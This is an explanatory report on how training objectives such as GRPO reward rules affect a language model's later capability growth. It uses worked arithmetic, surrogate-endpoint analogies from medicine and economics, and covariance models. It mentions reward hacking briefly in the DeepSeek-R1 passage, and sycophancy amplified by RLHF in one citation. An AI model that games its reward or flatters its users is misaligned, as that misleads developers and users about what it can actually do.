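# How training objectives affect an AI system's future capability growth: models, measurable predictors and the channels they miss

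## How training changes a model now and later

A training objective is the quantity that developers set a training process to increase or reduce. Developers usually train a language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time, to reduce its error in predicting the next piece or to increase the average score of its answers. The objective shapes the model's capability, meaning how well it performs a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. It also affects how much the model gains from later training and how much it helps people build its successors. Estimating these later effects requires some account of how training changes a model.

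### The stages of training

A language model has a fixed structure and a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps to lower or raise a measured quantity. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, sees no conceptual difference between this and fitting a straight line to data points, though the line has two parameters and a large model has hundreds of billions.

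In pretraining, the first stage, the training process runs through a huge body of text and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. A model gets most of its knowledge from this stage, which also uses most of the compute, the amount of calculation in a training run. Developers measure compute in arithmetic operations or in hours on a given type of chip. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a typical case. The team's largest model, with 375 billion parameters, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which took most of the compute. It was then trained with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, a stage developers call mid-training.

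A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. It also tends to reproduce whatever its training text contained, including harmful and biased speech, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out. Supervised fine-tuning addresses part of this by training the model further on example answers. The objective is still to reduce prediction error, but only errors on the answers count. This stage uses far less data than pretraining. In *Mellum2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe pretraining a coding model at the software company JetBrains on 10.6 trillion tokens, then fine-tuning one version of it on about 47 billion.

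In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers it is trained on. Researchers in this setting call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Each sampled answer receives a reward, a number that the training process uses to make similar answers more or less likely.

Rewards can come from human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. For preference rewards, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people would prefer. Its predictions then serve as rewards. A program can check an answer by comparing a number with the known solution or by running submitted code against tests. Kojic and colleagues used program checks because all their prompts allowed a clear check, which avoided the noise of a reward model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025),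 the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI also used program checks, partly because long training against a reward model tends to produce reward hacking, where the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. For general questions, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek-AI still used preference rewards, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage.

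Developers carry a model from one stage to the next as a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. Developers also save checkpoints in the middle of a stage, and some publish them. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies the release of a checkpoint from every major stage of one model, and the K2 Team released 380 checkpoints for its six models.

The order of training stages varies between models. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, with no supervised fine-tuning, then alternated the two methods for its main release. The largest K2-Horizon model received its last round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human preferences as a process that developers repeat with new preference data and updated reward models.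 "Later training" can therefore mean almost any of these stages, so an estimate has to name the one it concerns.

### From sixteen answers to an update

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, and the policy currently gives the right answer, 408, about a quarter of the time. The training process samples 16 answers, as DeepSeek-AI and Kojic and colleagues did for each prompt, and four are correct. A checking program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each of the other 12 a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.25.

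A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns each reward into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are, and here it is about 0.43. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. For each answer, the training software then works out which small change to the parameters would make that answer more probable, multiplies the change by the answer's advantage, and averages over the group. In symbols, leaving out the limits that working systems place on any single update:

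change in θ = η × average over i of [ Aᵢ × ∇ log π(answer i) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, Aᵢ for the advantage of answer i, and π(answer i) for the probability the policy gives that answer. ∇ marks the direction in which the logarithm of that probability rises fastest, and η is the step size. *COPO* (2025) summarises the method as making answers above the group average more likely and answers below it less likely.

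A policy with one parameter, θ, shows the size of the effect. It answers correctly with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ), so a success rate of 25 per cent corresponds to θ = −1.10. At that point, raising θ increases the log-probability of a correct answer at a rate of 0.75 and lowers that of a wrong answer at a rate of 0.25. The average in the formula is (4 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 12 × 0.58 × 0.25) ÷ 16, or about 0.43, and both the right and the wrong answers contribute to raising θ. With a step size of 1, θ rises to −0.67 and the success rate rises to 34 per cent. Real runs move each parameter far less per step and take hundreds or thousands of steps over many prompts.

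The same arithmetic for other results shows how strongly the update depends on where the policy already stands:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

When all 16 answers are correct, the group average is 1, every reward equals the average, and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero when all 16 answers are wrong. Both kinds of group yield what *F-GRPO* (2026) calls zero learning signal, because the method learns only from differences within a group. Developers commonly discard such groups. To make up for the losses, Kojic and colleagues sample about one and a half times as many groups as they need.

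Groups with one or two correct answers do produce an update, but *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes it as sparse and noisy because it depends on the few answers that happened to succeed. If the only correct answer to 17 × 24 came from two arithmetic mistakes that cancelled out, the update makes the model more likely to repeat those mistakes.

Some developers, including Kojic and colleagues, don't divide by the standard deviation and only compare each reward with the average of the other 15. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on mathematics problems for three ways of handling the division. A group with identical rewards provides no signal under any of these variants.

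### What a score leaves out

Developers usually report capability on such problems as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. If the policy gets a problem right 25 per cent of the time, the probability that at least one of 16 independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 99 per cent.

Two much harder problems, one that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts and one that it never solves, have almost the same pass@1 score. In reinforcement learning, about 15 per cent of groups of 16 attempts at the first problem will contain a correct answer and so produce an update, while the second problem produces no updates. A group in which all 16 answers are correct also produces no update. Such groups become more common as the policy improves on a fixed set of problems, and *Difficulty-Estimated Policy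 Optimization* (2026) describes how this shrinks the useful part of each batch as training goes on.

Two checkpoints with equal scores today can therefore gain quite different amounts from the same further training. How much a checkpoint gains also depends on which training comes next. A policy that always answers 17 × 24 correctly gains nothing more from that prompt under GRPO, but may gain a lot from harder mathematics. Training on one subject can prepare a model for another. For two of its smaller models, the K2 Team began reinforcement learning on coding from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics, because this worked better than starting from the mid-trained model.

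When the team applied its mathematics recipe to a late mid-training checkpoint of its smallest model, the policy's answers lost nearly all their variety, which researchers call entropy collapse. A policy in that state will tend to give 16 near-copies of one answer, which all earn the same reward. To remedy this, the team alternated mathematics with coding.

### Three horizons

The factors an estimate must include depend on how far ahead it extends. We treat three horizons separately below: the rest of the same training run, the next stage of training, and the next generation of models.

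Within a single training run, the objective stays fixed, and capability growth is the change in capability per step or per unit of compute. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps, with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Over that run, its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Someone looking at an early checkpoint would have wanted to know how much of that rise was still to come.

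The next stage usually brings a new objective, so the earlier stage matters through the checkpoint it produced. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning runs that used the same prompts in the same order and differed only in the starting checkpoint. The checkpoint that had gone through an extra mid-training stage had an average reward of 0.308 during the run, against 0.295 for the other, and its answers were 12 per cent shorter. The advantage carried over from the earlier stage was real but modest, and the runs lasted only 20 updates. An average taken during the run also combines a better starting position with faster improvement, and someone planning a longer run would need to tell them apart.

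The next generation of models usually starts pretraining from scratch, so it inherits no parameters from the present one. Present models still influence their successors by writing code, running experiments and producing training text for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed, on their own, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. An objective that makes a model better at such tasks can therefore speed up the development of a later model that never trains on that objective. Growth at this horizon is measured per month or year, and it depends on both the model and how staff use its help.

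### Why people want the estimates

Developers have to commit most of their compute before they know how capable the model will be. Because pretraining uses so much of it, the K2 Team chose its learning rates and mix of training text beforehand, using smaller experiments and predicted scores. Reinforcement learning is also starting to need a lot of compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's took 100,000 H800 GPU hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to its successor, o3. They aim to judge a training method from the early part of a run, so that developers don't have to run every candidate to the end.

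A forecast is also useful during a training run. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe models as snapshots of a process that changes over time, and argue that a developer who sees early where a run is heading can still change the data or stop. They say the field has been reasonably successful at predicting pretraining error from model size and compute. Capabilities are harder to predict, and they are what a buyer, a regulator or the team running the next stage cares about.

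A government deciding how soon it needs new safeguards is in effect relying on an estimate of the pace of AI progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this pace determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. OpenAI has argued for requiring laboratories to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI development, but much of the evidence stays private. In his post, which accompanied an outside review of Anthropic's research, McCandlish defended the company's decision to redact exactly what was driving its progress, partly on the grounds that publishing it would show others how to go faster. Outside forecasters often have to work from published scores and partial disclosures, and the two hard problems above illustrate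 that a model about to improve can have the same score as one that is stuck.

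## State what is to be estimated and choose a method

Estimating whether an objective speeds up progress requires specifying what the objective replaces, what counts as progress and over what period. For example, suppose a developer trains a coding model with GRPO, giving a program a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and is considering rewarding the share of tests passed instead. Partial credit would leave fewer groups of 16 answers with identical rewards, so more groups would produce an update. But it would also reinforce programs that handle only the easy cases. The developer wants a single number that reflects both effects.

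### The quantity

Let Y stand for capability at the chosen horizon. Every training run has two possible values of Y, one under the new objective and one under the old, and the developer can observe only one of them. The effect is the average difference:

effect = average of [ Y(new objective) − Y(old objective) ]

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a job-training programme on later employment in the same way, with people in place of training runs. For AI training, the average is over whatever the developer treats as chance, such as the random seed. The developer chooses what to treat as chance, and Biderman and colleagues note that researchers who average over seeds are declaring the details of any one seed to be noise.

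For the coding model, a complete statement of the estimate might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Change made | Reward equal to the share of tests passed |
| Alternative | Reward of 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 |
| Capability | pass@1 on 500 unseen coding problems, with no worked examples in the prompt |
| Horizon | End of the next stage, reinforcement learning on larger programs |
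| What stays fixed | Starting checkpoint, prompts, GPU hours in each stage, method used in the next stage |

The entry for capability includes the form of the prompt because it affects the score. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that one benchmark can give very different scores depending on whether the evaluator measures the probability of the right answer, puts worked examples in the prompt or simply asks the question. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, even the ranking of these methods changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. A checkpoint can therefore appear more capable than an earlier one just because it suits the test format better.

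The sign of the estimated effect can depend on whether the comparison holds training steps or compute fixed. Suppose training with the old reward adds 10 points over 1,000 steps and training with partial credit adds 12. Under the old reward, the checking program can stop at the first failed test, but partial credit requires it to run every test, which makes each step take 1.5 times as long. With the same GPU hours, training with partial credit completes only 667 steps and adds about 8 points, if gains are proportional to steps. The effect of switching to partial credit is therefore +2 points at equal steps and −2 at equal compute. Both estimates are correct, but a developer with limited GPU hours needs the one at equal compute.

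Over longer periods, the training objective may change staff and budgets. If a better coding model brings in revenue that pays for more compute, an estimate that holds compute fixed leaves out that effect. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) fix outside inputs such as labour and training compute because they want to know whether AI progress could accelerate without growth in them. Someone forecasting next year's models would normally let both vary.

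### Level, speed and ceiling

An objective can have an effect on level, raising capability once without changing its later growth. An effect on speed changes capability growth, meaning the gain per step, per training example or per year. An effect on the ceiling changes reachability, meaning the best expected performance a checkpoint can attain within a fixed training budget and a fixed set of methods.

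*No Second Run* gives a way to separate a model's current level from its speed of improvement. Its experiments fine-tune different base models on the same data from one subject, and for most models the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of data. The line's starting height gives the level and its slope gives the speed. Suppose one checkpoint scores 40 after 1,000 examples and gains 5 points with every tenfold increase in data, while another scores 34 and gains 8. The first leads by 45 to 42 at 10,000 examples, they tie at 100,000, and the second leads by 58 to 55 at a million. The first needs about four times as much data as the second to reach 58, but less than half as much to reach 45. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* that current capability need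 not determine the slope.

A ceiling can be hard to notice from a score. Take a fixed set of 100 problems with rewards of 0 or 1. Under GRPO, a policy that always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40 stays at a score of 60, because neither kind of problem produces an update. A policy that solves each problem half the time scores only 50, but it gets an update from all but about one group in 33,000 and may end up well above 60. Adding supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the 40 failures would move the first policy's ceiling, so a definition of reachability has to specify the methods allowed.

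When comparing one generation of models with the next, people often confuse the level of capability with the speed at which it grows. If a capability index rises by 12 points a year, a one-off gain of 3 points puts a developer three months ahead and keeps it there. Raising the pace from 12 to 13 points a year takes three years to yield the same 3 points, and yields more after that. Growth in capability can also differ from growth in algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues point out that efficiency could accelerate while capability did not, if models had a hard upper limit.

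### Two ways to get the number

A full-mechanism model represents each step from the training objective to later capability. For partial credit, it would need to cover how often each kind of program earns a reward, how the updates change the policy, and how the resulting checkpoint responds to the next stage. Because the reward is an explicit part of the model, the developer can use it to try out objectives that nobody has used in training. But every step has to be right, because errors can compound. If an estimate multiplies five steps together and overstates each by 20 per cent, the result is about 2.5 times too large.

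The alternative is to use a summary statistic, a measurable quantity that predicts the later effect without a model of every step behind it. This approach is well developed in economics. *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis* (Chetty, 2009) reviews formulas that express a policy's effect on welfare in terms of elasticities, the percentage responses that researchers can measure, without estimating the underlying preferences and technology. For example, if a good is taxed at £2 a unit and a small further increase cuts sales by 100 units, society loses about £200, because each lost unit was worth about £2 more to its buyer than it cost to make. The calculation doesn't require knowing why those buyers stopped buying. But it gives the wrong answer if they switch to a product that pollutes, because the formula leaves out the harm from pollution.

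Something similar already works in post-training, at least for predicting which problems a model will get better at. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares each problem's gain in a new reinforcement learning run with its gain in one existing checkpoint from a different family of runs on the same base model. The correlation was 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for another, higher than for any signal available before post-training. These correlations are useful for choosing problems, but even the higher one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and the runs compared had a good deal in common.

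Biderman and colleagues distinguish three tasks, each harder than the one before: predicting the result of training, intervening in a run, and designing a run to produce a specified result. A curve fitted to past runs may be enough for prediction. A developer who proposes a new objective needs more than that, because past runs did not use it.

### What happens when the objective changes

The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained why a relation that forecasts well can break down once a government acts on it. Economists were using statistical models fitted to past data to simulate new policies, and the models contained a Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In Lucas's account, sellers who see their own price rise cannot tell how much of the rise is general inflation, so they produce more only when prices rise faster than they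 expected:

output above trend (%) = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 per cent for years. In a year of 4 per cent inflation, output is 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1 per cent above trend, and the trade-off looks dependable in the data. If the government then makes 4 per cent inflation permanent, sellers come to expect it, and the extra output falls to 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0. The slope k can change too, and in Lucas's model it shrinks when the general price level becomes more erratic, because sellers then infer less from a rise in their own price.

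The forecasters of the day had a good short-term record, partly because they routinely revised the constants in their equations after recent errors. Lucas acknowledged this success but argued that it was no evidence of how untried policies would turn out.

Lucas's argument depends on people's expectations, and GRPO does not need the policy to have any. But the relation between a score and later capability may still depend on how training raised the score. If past gains in coding came from better general programming, each point may have been followed by substantial later improvement. A point gained from programs that pass half their tests could be followed by much less. His argument applies more directly across generations of models, since developers, customers and investors act on what they expect AI to do.

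His remedy was to estimate how the relation varies with the policy rule. Doing this for training would require records from runs under many different objectives. A full-mechanism model avoids the problem only as far as its parts stay the same when the objective changes. For example, the GRPO update formula holds for any reward, but an estimate of later gain per point of test score may hold only for the rewards that produced the data.

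### The surrogate condition

Medical trials face the same difficulty when doctors want to judge a treatment before enough patients have recovered or died. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) defined when an early measurement such as tumour response can serve as a surrogate for the true outcome. Under his definition, a treatment must affect the surrogate if and only if it affects the outcome. He turned this into a working criterion, which requires that the surrogate help predict the outcome and that, among patients with the same surrogate history, the risk of the outcome not depend on which treatment they received. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the criterion is hard to verify and matches Prentice's definition exactly only when the outcomes are binary.

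In training, the surrogate condition holds if an objective affects later capability only through the summary statistic being measured. This application is this report's own, so the medical and economic results below support it only by analogy. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) adapts surrogate theory to a different AI question, whether language models' answers can replace people's in an experiment.

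With a test score as the summary statistic, the possible paths are these:

- Objective → test score → later capability. If this is the only path and nothing else affects both the score and later capability, the condition holds.
- Objective → variety of the policy's answers → later capability. This is a side channel, because it bypasses the score.
- Quality of pretraining text → test score, and quality of pretraining text → later capability. Here a hidden common cause makes the two move together, even if raising the score would do nothing for later capability.

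Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for comparing hypertension drugs but would be unsuitable for cholesterol drugs, which work through a different mechanism. Similarly, a test score that is good enough for comparing two mixtures of training text may be unsuitable for comparing two reward rules.

Athey and colleagues add a requirement that they call comparability: a given surrogate value must go with the same average outcome in the past data as in the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both requirements as a demand that the relation between short-term and long-term outcomes stay the same, across treated and untreated groups in one case and across datasets in the other. Lucas's inflation example is a failure of comparability. If both requirements hold and the relation is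 a straight line, the estimate is a simple product:

later effect = effect on the score × later gain per point of score in past data

### A worked example, with two ways to get it wrong

Suppose partial credit raises the coding model's test score by 4 points. In the developer's past runs, each extra point on the test was associated with 1.5 more points of capability after the next stage. The estimated gain in capability after that stage is therefore 4 × 1.5 = 6 points.

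But partial credit also makes the policy's answers less varied, which leads to fewer useful updates later. This lowers the score at the end of the next stage by 5 points, a loss that the present score doesn't show. The true effect is 6 − 5 = +1, so the developer overestimated it sixfold despite measuring the 4 and the 1.5 correctly.

This has happened in medicine. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) cites an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments. Cholesterol fell by an average of 10 per cent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 per cent, as intended. But deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, and overall mortality was 1 per cent higher.

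The 1.5 can also be wrong even without a side channel. Suppose the past runs started from two kinds of checkpoint, and those pretrained on better text scored 10 points higher on the test and 15 points higher after the next stage. Dividing 15 by 10 gives 1.5 points of later capability per point of score. But the better text may have caused both differences. If so, an objective that raises the score without improving what the text improved will bring no later gain, and the true effect is 0. If one third of the relation is causal, each point of score adds 0.5 points of later capability, and the effect is +2.

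| Causal part of the 1.5 | No side channel | Side channel worth −5 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | +6 | +1 |
| 0.5 | +2 | −3 |
| None | 0 | −5 |

A developer who relied on the score would report +6 in all of these cases. To find the side channel, the developer has to measure something besides the score. Fleming and DeMets warn that a correlate of an outcome is not necessarily a valid surrogate for it, so to find out how much of the 1.5 is causal, the developer needs runs that start from the same checkpoint and raise the score through a known change.

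If the side channel can't be measured, a limit on its size still helps. A developer who trusts the 1.5 and is confident that any side channel changes the result by at most 5 points either way can report a range of +1 to +11. Athey and colleagues derive more general bounds of this kind. They also show that if the outcome can take any value and nobody can put a bound on the direct effect, the data can't rule out any answer.

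### More than one early measure

Athey and colleagues recommend combining several early measures. In advertising, for example, clicks may predict purchases well as long as the advertisements are informative. A clickbait advertisement raises clicks without producing sales, and tracking time spent on the website as well gives a better chance of noticing this. They make the same point about teaching to the test. For the coding model, it would be sensible to measure pass@16 as well as pass@1, which would make the side channel one of the measured paths. If pass@16 fell by 10 points, and each point had a causal value of 0.5 in the next stage, the combined estimate would be 6 − 5 = +1.

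"The Surrogate Index" tested a method for predicting long-term effects from short-term outcomes on a job-training programme in Riverside, California. It used data from 13,725 people at three other Californian sites to estimate how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt related to employment over nine years, then predicted the Riverside effect without using the long-term results there. The true effect was an increase of 6.4 percentage points in average employment. The prediction was 1.1 points using data from the first quarter alone and 6.1 points using six quarters. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would continue would have given 11.7 points, which is too high because the programme's benefits faded. This is encouraging for a single type of programme in one state, but showing that six quarters were enough required nine years of data.

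When the same records contain the treatment, the early measures and the final outcome, they also allow a direct test. Among cases with the same early measures, the treatment should make no further difference to the outcome. In Riverside it still made a large difference when the early measures covered nine months or less. A developer could run this test on past projects that used more than one objective. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* cautions that such checks can show that an assumption is false but can never confirm it.

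### Choosing a method at each horizon

The choice of method depends mostly on whether past data include changes like the proposed one, and on how soon and how cheaply the developer can observe the real outcome.

A summary statistic is usually the better choice for forecasting the rest of the same training run. The objective stays the same, so the relation between early and later scores is less likely to change, and the forecaster sees the outcome soon enough to correct mistakes. The forecaster should still watch for conditions absent from past runs, such as the collapse in variety that the K2 Team reported. Comparing two objectives by their early scores is riskier, because early scores may relate to later scores differently under each objective. If the reward is simple enough to calculate the updates, the forecaster can use a full-mechanism model to check whether they do.

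The developer can often run a small version of the next stage from both checkpoints, which measures some of what a summary statistic would have to assume. A summary statistic is defensible by itself if the objectives in earlier runs differed in the same way as the two being compared, and if knowing the objective in those runs did not improve predictions of later capability once the early measures were known. If an objective is unlike any before it, a full-mechanism model is worth building even if its numbers are rough, because it lists the paths from objective to later capability that the developer should measure.

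A developer estimating effects across generations has only a few past cases, each of which changed many things at once, and cannot repeat a year of research under a different objective. A simple slope fitted to these cases would be weak evidence, so some version of a full-mechanism model is hard to avoid. Cunningham and colleagues build theirs from elasticities that researchers can estimate separately. Errors multiply along the chain, so the result should be a range that reflects the uncertainty in every link, with a statement of whether labour and compute stay fixed.

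## Model which behaviours a reward strengthens, and how fast

In the simplest model of the full mechanism, a policy is a fixed list of strategies, and training changes only how often the policy uses each one. The model ignores most of what happens inside a neural network, but it gives a formula for how fast a capability grows under a given reward and shows how reward can rise while the capability falls.

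### The covariance formula

Let p₀(y) be the starting probability of strategy y and r(y) the average reward it earns. After an amount of training t, the model multiplies each probability by exp(t × r(y)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

pₜ(y) = p₀(y) × exp(t × r(y)) ÷ Z(t)

Z(t) is the total before rescaling. The quantity t measures how hard training has pushed towards reward, and it need not be proportional to the number of steps. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard result that the policy that best trades reward against the usual penalty has exactly this form. A weaker penalty corresponds to a larger t.

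Differentiating with respect to t gives the change in each probability:

dp(y)/dt = p(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Strategies with above-average rewards become more common and the others become rarer. Now let c(y) be the success rate of strategy y on the tasks the forecaster cares about, and C the policy's average success rate. Multiplying each change by c(y) and adding up gives

dC/dt = Σ p(y) × c(y) × (r(y) − average reward) = Cov(c, r)

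The covariance is positive when strategies with higher rewards tend to have higher success rates. If the reward is the success rate, the covariance is the variance of the reward. A variance cannot be negative, so average reward never falls in this model. It stops rising only when every strategy in use earns the same reward, just as a GRPO group with identical rewards produces no update.

### Three strategies for a hard task

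Suppose a coding model has three ways of approaching a hard problem. The developer is considering two rewards, one with a bonus for brevity. All the numbers are invented.

| Strategy | Probability | Hard-task success | Original reward | Reward with brevity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a familiar template | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Write code and patch it | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
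| Plan, write and test | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The average success rate is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.175. The covariance of success and reward is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For the original reward, this is 0.1135 − 0.175 × 0.545, or +0.018. With the brevity bonus, it is 0.1085 − 0.175 × 0.67, or −0.009. Average reward still rises with the bonus, at a rate equal to the reward's variance of 0.002, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

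The exponential formula also gives the results of longer training:

| t | Original reward: average | Original reward: hard-task success | Brevity bonus: average reward | Brevity bonus: hard-task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.545 | 0.175 | 0.670 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.628 | 0.334 | 0.679 | 0.136 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.606 | 0.686 | 0.107 |

Extrapolating linearly from the initial rate of 0.018 would give a success rate of 0.266 at t = 5, well below the 0.334 in the table. The covariance rises to 0.048 by then because the best strategy has become common enough to contribute substantially. It later shrinks as the success rate approaches 0.80, the success rate of the best strategy on the list.

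The covariance can even change sign during training. If the three rewards were 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80, the covariance would start at −0.0025 and success would dip to 0.171 by t = 3. But the third strategy has the highest reward, so it would eventually take over and success would approach 0.80. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about large t, where a few rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the initial direction. A covariance measured at one checkpoint is therefore a forecast only for the next stretch of training, and should be measured again as the run goes on.

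### How gradient updates differ

Policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, adjusts parameters instead of multiplying probabilities. In the simplest case, known as a tabular policy, every answer has its own adjustable score. The policy exponentiates the scores and rescales them to get probabilities, an operation called softmax. On average, each update changes an answer's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage A(y), the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, derive the effect on the probabilities. For one prompt, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, it is

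dp(y)/dt = p(y) × [ p(y) × A(y) − Σ p(z)² × A(z) ]

The gradient formula has an extra factor of p(y) inside the brackets that the exponential model lacks. This factor slows the growth of good answers that the policy rarely gives. In the coding example with the original reward, 56 per cent of the probability lost by the template strategy initially goes to the best strategy under the exponential model. Under the gradient formula, only 18 per cent does, and the middle strategy gets the rest.

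With other numbers, the two models predict opposite changes in how common a strategy becomes. Suppose three strategies have probabilities 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 0.8 and 1, and only the third can solve hard tasks. The covariance between reward and the ability to solve hard tasks is positive, so the exponential model predicts that the third strategy becomes more common. The gradient formula predicts that it becomes rarer, because the second strategy is 13 times as common and its score rises faster. Average reward rises under both models.

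*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that this attraction to mediocre answers can delay training arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. In one simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy concentrated on the mediocre answer and then stalled. When the researchers incorrectly set that answer's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best answer and learned faster than it had with the correct reward.

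An experiment by Shang and colleagues bears on the earlier question of whether to reward a program for passing some of its tests. They used GRPO to train the language model Qwen3-1.7B on prompts that each imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the strict reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the strict reward failed, as expected if the model almost never meets both constraints by chance.

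GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speeds again. As Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, point out, it divides each prompt's gradient by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. Applied to the exponential model, this turns the rate for a capability into

Cov(c, r) ÷ standard deviation of r

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a prompt with a 50 per cent success rate has about 25 times the reward variance of one with a 1 per cent success rate. After the division, the first prompt improves only about five times as fast as the second. The division also makes small differences in reward matter more. In the coding example, the brevity bonus spreads the rewards less than the original reward does, so before the division it does harm only half as fast as the original reward does good. After the division, the two rates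 are −0.19 and +0.20.

The evidence on whether to divide is mixed. Ge and colleagues found that dividing helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, but at 7 billion parameters the results were statistically indistinguishable. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement and a higher peak without the division. It used graded rewards, and dividing gives a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 much the same advantages as one with 0, 0.5 and 1. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a run divides before using a covariance to calculate a speed.

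### Accuracy and reward variance

When the reward comes from people's preferences, developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the ground truth, the reward that would express what people want. They compare accuracy with reward variance, the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the policy's average reward on that prompt. It also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn independently from the policy.

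Accuracy depends only on the ranking, while variance depends on how far apart the rewards are and on which answers the policy gives. In the coding example, the original reward ranks all three strategies correctly. Rewards of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.504 would give the same ranking, but the differences between them would be a hundred times smaller. This would make the covariance with hard-task success a hundred times smaller and the variance 10,000 times smaller.

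Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes training slow for any policy that generates text token by token through a softmax. The time needed to raise the average of any bounded score by a given amount satisfies

time ≥ K × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts at the start of training. K depends on the size of the gain, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the maximum length of an answer and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. A thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. For a tabular policy the power is −1/2, so the same drop makes the minimum time about 32 times longer. The score can be the training reward, the ground truth or success on a hard task.

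The proof begins with an earlier result that, under softmax, the gradient of average reward becomes small when the reward variance is small. Training could still speed up if the gradient grew quickly after the first few updates, but Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives also become small, which prevents this. The parameters therefore stay close to their starting values for some time, so the policy's average score on any measure cannot change much.

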